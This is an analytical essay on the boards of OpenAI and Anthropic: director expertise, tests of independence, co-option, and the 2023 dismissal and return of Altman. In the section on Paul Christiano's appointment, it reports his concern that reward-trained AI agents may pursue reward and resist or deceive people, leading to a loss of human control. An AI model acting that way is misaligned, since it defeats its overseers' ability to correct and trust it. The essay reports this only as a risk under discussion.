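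The kind of expert also matters. A banker on a bank's board is more like a director who has built and sold AI products than one who has spent years studying how models fail. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that US banks with strong and independent risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better results during it. Together with the study by Minton and colleagues, this suggests that understanding a risky product is not enough to make a board careful. Directors also need a reason to care about the people who bear the losses, and the company needs staff whose job is to measure those losses.

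### Directors with other jobs

An expert whom a company wants on its board is likely to be in demand elsewhere. In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, Fich and Shivdasani (2006) called a board busy if at least half of its outside directors sat on three or more boards. They found that large US companies with busy boards were less profitable, had lower market values relative to book value, and were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results.

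But an earlier study, *Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard, 2003), found no sign that directors with several board seats shirked their duties or that their companies faced more lawsuits for securities fraud. Both studies have the usual problem that good companies can attract sought-after directors.

Two later papers examined changes in directors' workloads that the companies studied had not chosen. When a director or chief executive dies, the company's surviving directors have more to do and less time for their other boards. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted Directors*, found that share prices at those other companies fell. Hauser (2018), in *Busy Directors and Firm Performance*, examined mergers that abolished a board and freed its members' time, and found that the other companies those directors served became more profitable. These results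 suggest that busyness does harm, at least on average.

Young companies may be an exception. Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, found that busy directors helped companies that had recently listed their shares, probably because such companies need advice and contacts more than monitoring. Anthropic will soon be newly listed too, but its reported value of over a trillion dollars makes it very different from the others.

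All these studies count board seats, but a full-time job as a chief executive takes far more of a person's week than a third directorship, and several directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have such a job. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *Why Do Firms Appoint CEOs as Outside Directors?*, found that outside chief executives generally made no difference to the operating performance of the companies whose boards they joined. That is mildly reassuring about profits, but the finding doesn't show whether someone who runs a large company can find 15 hours for a safety report in the week before a launch.

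### Who sits on the boards

In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation, including Altman. Two others have long experience building software. Bret Taylor, the chair, was co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and co-founded the AI company Sierra, according to The Information, and Adam D'Angelo was chief technology officer of Facebook before he ran Quora. Inside Philanthropy describes Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as the board's safety researcher. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, led the National Security Agency. The foundation has since announced the appointments of David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, and Paul Christiano, who studies AI safety.

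Anthropic's board has fewer technical outsiders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* names six directors, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. The other four are Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, who co-founded the data software company Confluent, was still on the board in May 2026, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, but is not on Financial Express' later list.

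The table groups everyone by main background. It also includes the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as listed in October 2026 in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

| Body | AI research | Technology companies | Science, health or security | Finance, law or government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Kolter, Christiano | Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman* | Nakasone, Desmond-Hellmann | Ogunlesi, Seligman, Vélez, Vince |
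| Anthropic board | Dario Amodei* | Daniela Amodei*, Hastings | Narasimhan | Razavi, Liddell |
| Anthropic's trust | None | None | Shah, Fontaine, Stubbs | Bernanke |

*Executive of the company

The chief executive is the only AI researcher on Anthropic's board. If he and the head of safety agree that a test result is reassuring, no other director has the training to find a flaw in it unaided. OpenAI's board has two outsiders who could find such a flaw, and both sit on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can delay a release.

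Anthropic's directors are stronger in risk management. Narasimhan oversaw drug development at Novartis before he became its chief executive, and a drug company has to prove to a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic welcomed Narasimhan for his years of experience in getting powerful new technology to people safely and at scale. But Financial Express points out that the company is expanding into biology and drug discovery, where his knowledge would help it commercially. An appointment notice rarely shows whether a company valued a director's expertise more for oversight or for sales.

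### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, to its board and to the SSC, which Kolter chairs. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people rate highly. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He may attend board meetings at OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models, but has no vote there.

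Christiano's (2026) *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, a blog post, sets out his reasons. His main concern is that humans could permanently lose control of AI systems, and soon. He expects that companies may automate AI research within several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve the systems that do the research, and those systems would improve the next ones. If this loop is strong enough, he thinks six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade.

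Christiano's second concern is that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for achieving results. An agent trained this way may learn to pursue the reward, or something close to it, and to resist or deceive people who stand in the way. He writes that this worry was long theoretical, but that recent incidents suggest it is now practical. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says these figures express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

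He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it substantially if it took steps such as slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence about its safeguards. He says his decision neither endorses nor criticizes OpenAI's safety practices, and he asks people to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

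A director with these views is unlikely to repeat the pattern of the bank experts. He has said publicly how large he thinks the danger is, so it will be awkward for him to approve a launch without good reason. The OpenAI Foundation said that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". But his colleagues could come to rely on him too much. If the other nine directors treat a technical question as settled once Christiano and Kolter have spoken, the board's judgement on it will be no better than theirs.

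Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, including for capabilities that matter to national security. If he kept all his duties there, he could help the government test a model he oversees as a director, or one made by a competitor. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement therefore states that, in his government role, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

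Recusal deals with the most obvious conflict, but evaluating models was a large part of his government work, so the public body loses some of its expert's most useful work to the company. If he saw anything confidential about other developers' models while he was there, recusal cannot make him forget it. At OpenAI, he will also be judging a research programme he once ran, which uses a method he helped invent.

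He was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, and left in 2024 to join the government's AI safety institute. In less than a decade, he has worked for one leading developer, helped to oversee its main rival and advised the government on both. This reflects how few people have expertise in alignment. A board that insisted on an alignment expert with no past or present tie to any developer would have very few candidates, and legal tests of independence catch only some of these ties.

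Anthropic has had a similar case with a policy expert. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. In August he left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company while he was a trustee. But overseers who think the company may one day offer them a senior job have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if they own no shares.

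### Does Anthropic's trust need safety experts?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise as the fields trustees are meant to know. The four current trustees cover most of these fields, and one seat is empty. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, the first field on the list.

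Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, expects Anthropic's trust to run the company once enough of the founders have left. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he criticizes the trust because it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who cannot judge whether a safety team's worries are serious may appoint directors who lack the same expertise.

When Anthropic appointed Cuéllar, it defended the trust's mix of backgrounds by saying that AI is more than a matter of technology or business and will affect global health, international security and society as a whole. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis after decades of academic work on earlier ones, and Anthropic expects him to help it anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. An alignment researcher would have little to offer on that question. Stubbs is closer to the technical work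 than his title suggests. He has managed large scientific projects, advises the US government as a member of the science group JASON, and has written about how to keep research reproducible when an AI model can answer the same question in different ways. He would probably recognize the problem with the 97% refusal rate.

The trust's main power is to elect directors, and choosing people is a different task from reading test results. University trustees who know little physics can still appoint a good president. On this view, the trustees should be good judges of character who are free of the company's influence, and they can put safety experts on the board.

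The trust's appointees have been a majority of Anthropic's board since Narasimhan joined in April 2026, but none of the current outside directors comes from AI research. Kahn notes that the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. To do that, they need to understand the risks themselves. The case for a broadly chosen trust would be much more convincing if the trustees used vacancies on the board or in their own ranks to bring in one or two people who could understand a safety report without help from the managers who wrote it.

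## What makes a director independent

A director who understands a safety report must also be free to act on it. She may hesitate to delay a launch if her own company is waiting for the model, or if the chief executive is an old friend. Lawmakers and stock exchanges have written tests for such ties, but the tests define independence differently, and most exist to protect investors.

A director can be independent of one party and close to another. The most familiar kind of independence is from management, which means that she has no job at the company, no pay from it beyond her director's fee, and no relative among its executives. She may still have ties to investors. Yasmin Razavi, for example, doesn't work for Anthropic, but her firm, Spark Capital, has invested in it. An ordinary company might welcome such a tie, since a director with investors' money at stake will watch how managers spend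 it. But the board of a mission-controlled developer sometimes has to put the mission ahead of returns, and firms like hers would bear part of the cost.

A customer may want the next model early and at a low price, while a supplier that builds data centres profits when developers train larger models. Friendship may involve no money, which makes it hard for a court or regulator to measure.

### Fixed rules on stock exchanges

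Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion invites Ingrid Holm, a fictional executive, to join its board. She runs a hospital-software company that has annual revenue of $600 million and pays the developer $40 million a year to use its models. She has never worked for the developer, but she owns $5 million of its shares. She shared a flat with the developer's chief executive at university, and their families still spend part of every summer together.

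Nasdaq, the exchange on which Anthropic plans to list, generally requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent. The board must decide that each independent director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. Nasdaq's Rule 5605 also lists ties that prevent a director from counting as independent, regardless of the board's view. A director is not independent if, in the past three years, the company employed her, paid her more than $120,000 in any twelve months for anything except board service, or had a close relative of hers as an executive officer.

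A director who is an executive of a customer or supplier is also not independent under the rule if, in the current year or any of the past three, either company paid the other more than 5% of the recipient's gross revenue or $200,000, whichever is larger.

Holm passes Nasdaq's fixed rules. Her company's $40 million is 0.4% of the developer's revenue and below the $500 million limit. Owning shares doesn't in itself disqualify her, and none of the fixed rules covers friendship, although the other directors could still decide that the friendship disqualifies her.

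Holm would fail the New York Stock Exchange's test, which limits payments in either direction to $1 million or 2% of the revenue of the director's own company, whichever is larger. For Holm's company, 2% is $12 million. The New York test reflects her position better than Nasdaq's because it measures the developer's bill against the revenue of the company she runs, while Nasdaq's measures how much her company's business matters to the developer. Neither measures how hard it would be for her to switch suppliers, and a hospital-software company could depend completely on a model that costs it very little.

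Federal rules are stricter for a listed company's audit committee. A committee member may not accept any consulting or advisory fee from the company, including fees for investment banking or financial advice paid to a bank where the member is an executive.

OpenAI has no listed shares, so no exchange's rules bind it yet. Anthropic has filed to list on Nasdaq, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*. It will be exempt from several of Nasdaq's requirements because its trust controls most board seats, as KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, but the audit committee rules will still apply.

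### How Delaware's courts decide

Both developers are Delaware corporations. In a lawsuit, Delaware judges ask whether a particular director could judge a particular matter impartially, and they may consider ties that stock exchange rules don't list.

In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), shareholders accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of selling shares before bad news became public. Oracle asked two directors who had joined the board after the sales to decide whether the company should pursue the claim. Both were tenured professors at Stanford University. They concluded, in a report of more than 1,100 pages, that Oracle should drop the case.

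Judge Leo Strine refused to let the two Stanford professors end the lawsuit because they had not proved that they were independent. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of them. Another was a Stanford graduate who had donated generously to the university. A third, Ellison, had given it millions and was considering giving more. The two professors gained nothing personally from these gifts, and their jobs were secure. Strine still thought they would find it hard to accuse people with these ties to Stanford of insider trading, and he wrote that "homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus". The accused directors later won the case, so the professors' conclusion that it should end may well have been correct.

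The Delaware Supreme Court gave less weight to social ties in *Beam v. Stewart* (2004). It held that directors who moved in the same circles as Martha Stewart, the founder and controlling shareholder of her company, could still judge a claim against her. The burden of proof partly explains the difference. Oracle's professors had to prove their own independence, whereas the shareholder who sued Stewart had to give reasons to doubt the directors' independence. In *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (2015), the court found enough reason to doubt the independence of a director who had been the chairman's close friend for 50 years and worked full time at a company over which the chairman had influence.

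In March 2025, Delaware's legislature made such challenges harder at listed companies. If the board has determined that a director meets the exchange's criteria for independence, judges must now presume that she is disinterested in any transaction to which she is not a party. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with substantial and specific facts about a material interest or relationship. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments against a constitutional challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026). Anthropic's directors can benefit from the presumption once the company lists its shares, but OpenAI's directors cannot while their company remains private.

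These cases and amendments mostly concern lawsuits against insiders, or deals in which an insider has an interest. A model launch seldom involves a contract with an insider, so a court may never examine whether the directors who approved it were independent.

### California's limit on paid directors

California has a simpler rule for charities. Section 5227 of its Corporations Code applies to "public benefit corporations", which in that law are charitable nonprofits, rather than for-profit companies such as OpenAI Group. At most 49% of a nonprofit's directors may be people it has paid for services in the previous 12 months, or their close relatives. Reasonable pay for serving as a director doesn't count.

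The section does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, which is incorporated in Delaware, or Anthropic, which is not a charity. The Foundation would comply anyway, because Altman is the only executive among its 11 directors. The section stops a charity's staff and their families from taking over its board, but it does not cover a director like Holm, whose company pays the developer rather than being paid by it.

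| Test | Is Holm independent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No job in management | Yes | She has never worked for the developer |
| Nasdaq's fixed rules | Yes | Her company provides 0.4% of the developer's revenue |
| New York Stock Exchange's fixed rules | No | Her company pays more than 2% of its own revenue to the developer |
| Delaware's case-by-case inquiry | Doubtful in a claim against the chief executive | She is his close friend and her company relies on his |
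| Delaware's 2025 presumption, on Nasdaq | Yes, unless a shareholder rebuts it | The board has found that she meets Nasdaq's criteria |
| California's 49% rule | Yes | The developer does not pay her for services |

### Independence and company performance

Research has found little evidence that formal independence raises profits. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) covered more than 900 large US companies. Bhagat and Black measured each board's independence as the proportion of independent directors minus the proportion of current executives. A ten-person board with seven independent directors, two executives and the company's former lawyer would score 0.5.

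They compared these scores with several measures of performance between 1985 and 1995, including stock returns, return on assets and Tobin's Q. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but this did not appear to help. Companies with more independent boards performed no better than others. This fits the later finding by Duchin and colleagues that outside directors help some companies and hurt others, which could leave an average effect near zero.

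Independence seems to matter more for replacing the chief executive, one of the board's main tasks. *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) found that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely than those dominated by insiders to replace the chief executive after poor results. A mission-controlled developer might need a board that can do this even if independence added nothing to its profits.

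Bhagat and Black suggested that some directors who count as independent may be beholden to the chief executive in ways the usual definitions are too crude to cover. For example, a director may feel grateful to the person who invited her onto the board, even if no money has changed hands since.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested this idea in *Co-opted Boards*. They defined co-option as the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. Chief executives usually have some say in who joins, so later arrivals may feel loyal to them. In their sample of large US companies between 1996 and 2010, just under half of the average board was co-opted.

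The study compared how closely boards with different levels of co-option seemed to monitor their chief executives. Where co-option was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Their pay was also higher, but no more sensitive to performance, and their companies invested more. The share of the board made up of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive predicted monitoring better than the share of all independent directors did.

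A successful chief executive stays longer, so more of his directors will have arrived after him, and the board also has less reason to dismiss him. The study controlled for tenure, but directors were not assigned to companies at random. Later evidence on corporate misconduct, an outcome closer to a public mission, points the same way. *Fiduciary Duty or Loyalty?* (Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues, 2021) found more misconduct at US companies with more co-opted independent directors.

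Calculating co-option for OpenAI requires deciding when Altman took office. He became chief executive in 2019 and briefly lost the job in November 2023. Of the Foundation's 11 directors, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo served on the board before 2019. Bret Taylor became chair after Altman's dismissal and return, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

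The other eight directors joined later. Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman arrived in March 2024, when Altman regained his board seat. Paul Nakasone joined that June (OpenAI, 2024), and Zico Kolter followed in August. Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025, and David Vélez, Robin Vince and Paul Christiano joined in 2026.

Nine of the 11 directors are co-opted if the count starts in 2019, and eight if it starts with Altman's return, which excludes Taylor because he joined under the agreement that brought Altman back. Altman counts towards the size of the board but not as co-opted, even though he rejoined it in 2024. The figures for the board of OpenAI Group exclude Kolter and Christiano because they have no vote on it.

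Dario Amodei has been Anthropic's chief executive since he and six others founded the company. Financial Express reports that his sister Daniela, another founder, chairs the board. In the table, both founders count as having arrived together, so neither is co-opted. All four outside directors joined later.

| Board | Co-opted directors | Board size | Co-option | Earlier directors the company calls independent |
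|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, counting from 2019 | 9 | 11 | 82% | 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation, counting from Altman's return | 8 | 11 | 73% | 2 |
| OpenAI Group, counting from 2019 | 7 | 9 | 78% | 1 |
| OpenAI Group, counting from Altman's return | 6 | 9 | 67% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 6 | 67% | 0 |

These figures are all well above the study's average. Anthropic's figure means less than it seems to, because Amodei is a founder who has been chief executive from the start, so any director from outside the founding group had to join after him. Anthropic's trust also chose most of the outside directors, which weakens the assumption that they owe their seats to Amodei.

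OpenAI's figure is more worrying. Most of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman left the board when he returned, so people who joined later had seen what happened to directors who opposed him. Altman has also been a voting director during every appointment since March 2024. But co-option measures only when directors joined, so Christiano, who has publicly said that the industry's current course is unsafe, counts the same as a director who would approve anything Altman proposed.

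### The independence conditions at OpenAI

Delaware law does not require a public benefit corporation to have a majority of independent directors, and OpenAI's original restructuring proposal did not mention one, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff who opposed the restructuring. The restructuring agreements added a requirement for an independent majority.

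The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires most directors of OpenAI Group to be independent. An independent director may not be an employee or member of management, and must have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment". OpenAI Group must also have three committees made up solely of independent directors, which cover audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. A listed company under a parent's control could ask an exchange to exempt it from some of these requirements, but an exemption would not release OpenAI from its agreement with California.

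The wording is broad enough to cover customers, suppliers, shareholdings and friends. "Could compromise" is also a lower threshold for disqualifying someone than Nasdaq's "would interfere". But the memorandum leaves the decision to OpenAI Group's own board, and it sets no fixed limits on payments and no waiting period for former employees. It doesn't bar Altman or the director whose status is in question from that vote, although OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy might.

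Not For Private Gain objected to this arrangement in 2025 and asked the attorneys general to scrutinise the board's decisions. Directors have a reason to be generous to one another, since each may need the same favour. A vague test can also help managers remove a director they find inconvenient. Altman's proposal in April 2023 that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest shows the danger.

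### Directors whose companies are customers

In mid-2026, OpenAI described every director of its Foundation except Altman as independent. That July, it appointed Vélez and Vince to both boards. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* reports that the Wall Street Journal presented them as the kind of independent directors public investors expect. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, citing the Journal, reports that Vince will also chair the audit committee.

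Vélez's bank, Nubank, and Vince's, BNY, both use OpenAI's products, and OpenAI features them as customers on its website. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the restructured company "potentially noncompliant" with the majority requirement because so many directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Writing before Christiano joined, it counted six of the Foundation's ten directors:

- Altman has investments in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences.
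- Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a platform that is a major OpenAI customer.
- Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- Vélez and Vince lead banks that buy from OpenAI.

All six sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which has nine directors and so needs five independent ones for a majority. If every tie on the list disqualified a director, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be independent. But the board would still have its majority if two of the five listed directors who do not work for OpenAI qualified. Not For Private Gain concedes that OpenAI meets the requirement under a narrow definition of independence, since Altman is the only director who works for the company.

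The rule for committees is stricter. If Vince is not independent, he cannot sit on the audit committee, however many other directors are independent. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that all three committees existed or of who sat on them.

The OpenAI Foundation defended the two appointments by citing the men's experience. It said both had combined innovation with disciplined governance, and Taylor said their knowledge would be invaluable as OpenAI serves more businesses and people. Vince was chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs before he went to BNY, and that background could help a developer decide whether its safeguards are good enough. Many large companies now buy AI services, so barring customers from the board would exclude many people who have recently run a large company. Someone whose bank relies on a model may also know more about how the model fails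 than a director who has only seen the test report.

Both men would also probably pass the exchanges' tests on payments. BNY had revenue of $18.6 billion in 2024 and Nubank $11.5 billion. Under the New York Stock Exchange's 2% rule, BNY would have to spend at least $370 million a year with OpenAI before Vince was disqualified, and Nubank about $230 million. Either would be an enormous amount to spend with one software supplier. But if OpenAI lists its shares, it could not keep Vince on the audit committee while paying BNY for financial advice.

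The argument from experience is weaker when used to defend the whole board. A retired bank chief would know much of what Vince knows and have no current contract, though her knowledge of AI would go out of date sooner. The board also needs some directors with no business interest in the outcome, and each appointment of a customer or supplier leaves fewer places for them.

These ties create different incentives. A bank wants cheap and capable models but could lose customers if one leaked their data, so Vélez and Vince have some reason to be cautious. A data-centre investor has more to gain from continued growth in computing and might lose money if developers slowed down. Taylor's company needs access to OpenAI's models and could suffer if OpenAI launched a competing product. A director can leave the room while the board discusses a contract with his own company, but he can't easily do that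 for a decision that affects every customer, such as delaying a major model.

### The earlier rule on financial stakes

Before the 2023 crisis, OpenAI had a rule that was much easier to check. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the new business at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts to investors and employees.

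Under that rule, Holm could have joined the board only as part of the minority, and she could not have voted when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. If she had sold her $5 million of shares, neither restriction would have applied, even though her company still depended on the developer and she still spent her summers with its chief executive. The rule also did not cover interests outside the partnership, such as Altman's role in the startup fund.

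The 2025 memorandum covers many more kinds of tie than the 2019 rule but sets no limit on how many directors may own shares. The 2019 rule barred directors with a financial stake from voting when the mission and profit conflicted. The memorandum lets OpenAI Group's directors vote on safety and security whatever they own, but requires them to consider only the mission when they do. A lawyer can use the company's records to check who owns shares, but proving what a director considered when she voted is much harder.

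## Why dismissing a chief executive is hard: OpenAI in November 2023

Directors who are informed, competent and independent must also be able to carry out their decisions. Their strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, but by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year and nobody replaced them, so Sutskever and the three outside directors were just enough for a majority of the remaining six. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reports that the vote to dismiss Altman was 4–0.

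The directors told very few people beforehand. GeekWire, a technology news site, reconstructed the events from more than 200 court documents, a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his case. On Thursday night the directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. She phoned Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon on Friday that he was dismissed. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no board seat.

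OpenAI (2023) publicly announced that the directors had concluded from a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The directors also removed Greg Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

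By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed an estimate that hiring the whole team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion and reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

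On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Nadella publicly offered jobs to Altman and key members of his team.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 people signed within hours, and the total later rose to more than 700 of roughly 770 employees. Particle News' *Nadella backs OpenAI's profit pivot as Sutskever details case against Altman* puts the share at 95%. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

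Many of the signatories had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.

The two sides agreed terms on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an internal investigation into his conduct (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

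Altman had asked Microsoft's leaders about possible directors while he negotiated. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella testified that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports similar testimony from Bret Taylor, who said that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. The board did have these formal powers, but by Tuesday the outgoing directors were in a poor position to insist on any candidate.

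### The talks with Anthropic

Press reports in November 2023 said that OpenAI's directors had approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic and that he had turned them down. Reuters reports that Sutskever later confirmed in court that the remaining directors had gone further and met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. In an earlier deposition, described by Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever said that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. He attributed the end of the talks to practical obstacles.

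The witnesses disagree about who wanted the merger. Sutskever said he was unhappy about it, that other directors were far more supportive, and that Toner had suggested it. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied on social media that she had arranged the call or that other directors favoured a merger. She testified that the board discussed both a merger and Amodei as chief executive, and that she thought this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026).

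A merger with Anthropic would have given the board an experienced leader and several hundred people who could build large models. But it would have meant responding to a dispute over Altman's honesty by putting a competitor's executives in charge. Toner had published a paper weeks earlier that compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI, so many employees would probably have thought she had wanted the merger all along.

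### Why legal authority was not enough

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone else stay at the company. California refuses to enforce almost all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so hundreds of people could have started work at Microsoft as soon as it was ready to take them on.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's money and on its computers to train and run models. Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit business, according to a Microsoft executive's testimony reported by GeekWire. Microsoft also held a licence to use OpenAI's technology. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have had the people, the computers and the right to build on existing models, while the nonprofit would have had full legal control of a company with almost no employees.

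Microsoft's contracts also restricted the board's alternatives. An internal OpenAI memo from 2019 listed mergers and changes to the company's structure among the major decisions that needed investors' approval, and Microsoft had invested enough to block them. The board would therefore probably have needed Microsoft's consent to merge with Anthropic, at a time when Microsoft was offering to hire OpenAI's staff.

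The directors made their position worse by not publishing their evidence. Nadella testified that he could not get clear reasons from them, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that even Shear, whom the directors had chosen, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing. An employee deciding whether to sign the letter had to rely on one vague sentence from four directors, two of whom she may never have met, and a phone call from a colleague who wanted Altman back.

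The directors would have had trouble publishing a persuasive case. WSOC-TV's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* reports Toner's testimony that the dismissal had "no one single cause" and that the directors spoke of a pattern of behaviour. Proving a pattern takes many pages, and each incident may look trivial on its own. Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati, the interim chief executive, so publishing them would have exposed her as a source against Altman, whom she was trying to bring back.

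### When a threat of dismissal is credible

Dismissing a chief executive serves the mission only if it gains more from his removal than it loses through the departures that follow. In symbols, the condition is

G > p × L

where G is the mission's gain from having a different chief executive, p is the chance that much of the staff leaves with the old one, and L is the loss to the mission if they do. Executives will take a threat of dismissal seriously only if they expect the directors to believe that this condition holds, and to go on believing it after the staff protest.

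The numbers in the table are invented. They show how each event could have changed the balance if removing Altman was worth 20 units to the mission.

| Stage | Chance of mass departure | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Better for the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday noon | 10% | 60 | 6 | Dismiss |
| After the first resignations | 30% | 60 | 18 | Dismiss, barely |
| After Microsoft's offer | 60% | 80 | 48 | Reinstate |
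| After 95% of staff sign | 90% | 80 | 72 | Reinstate |
| Same letter, but the board then convinces most staff | 20% | 80 | 16 | Dismiss, barely |

Microsoft's offer made leaving safer for employees, who would otherwise have given up their shares and looked for work separately, so more of them could credibly threaten to go. It also made their departure worse for the mission, because they would have regrouped inside an ordinary company where no nonprofit could control what they built. According to Luciano-Adams, Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

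The pending share sale gave employees a reason to want the old leadership back quickly, which also made a mass departure more likely. Meanwhile, the board had less and less to gain from removing Altman. The gain depended on a successor who would run the company differently, but the first interim chief executive wanted Altman back and the second was threatening to leave.

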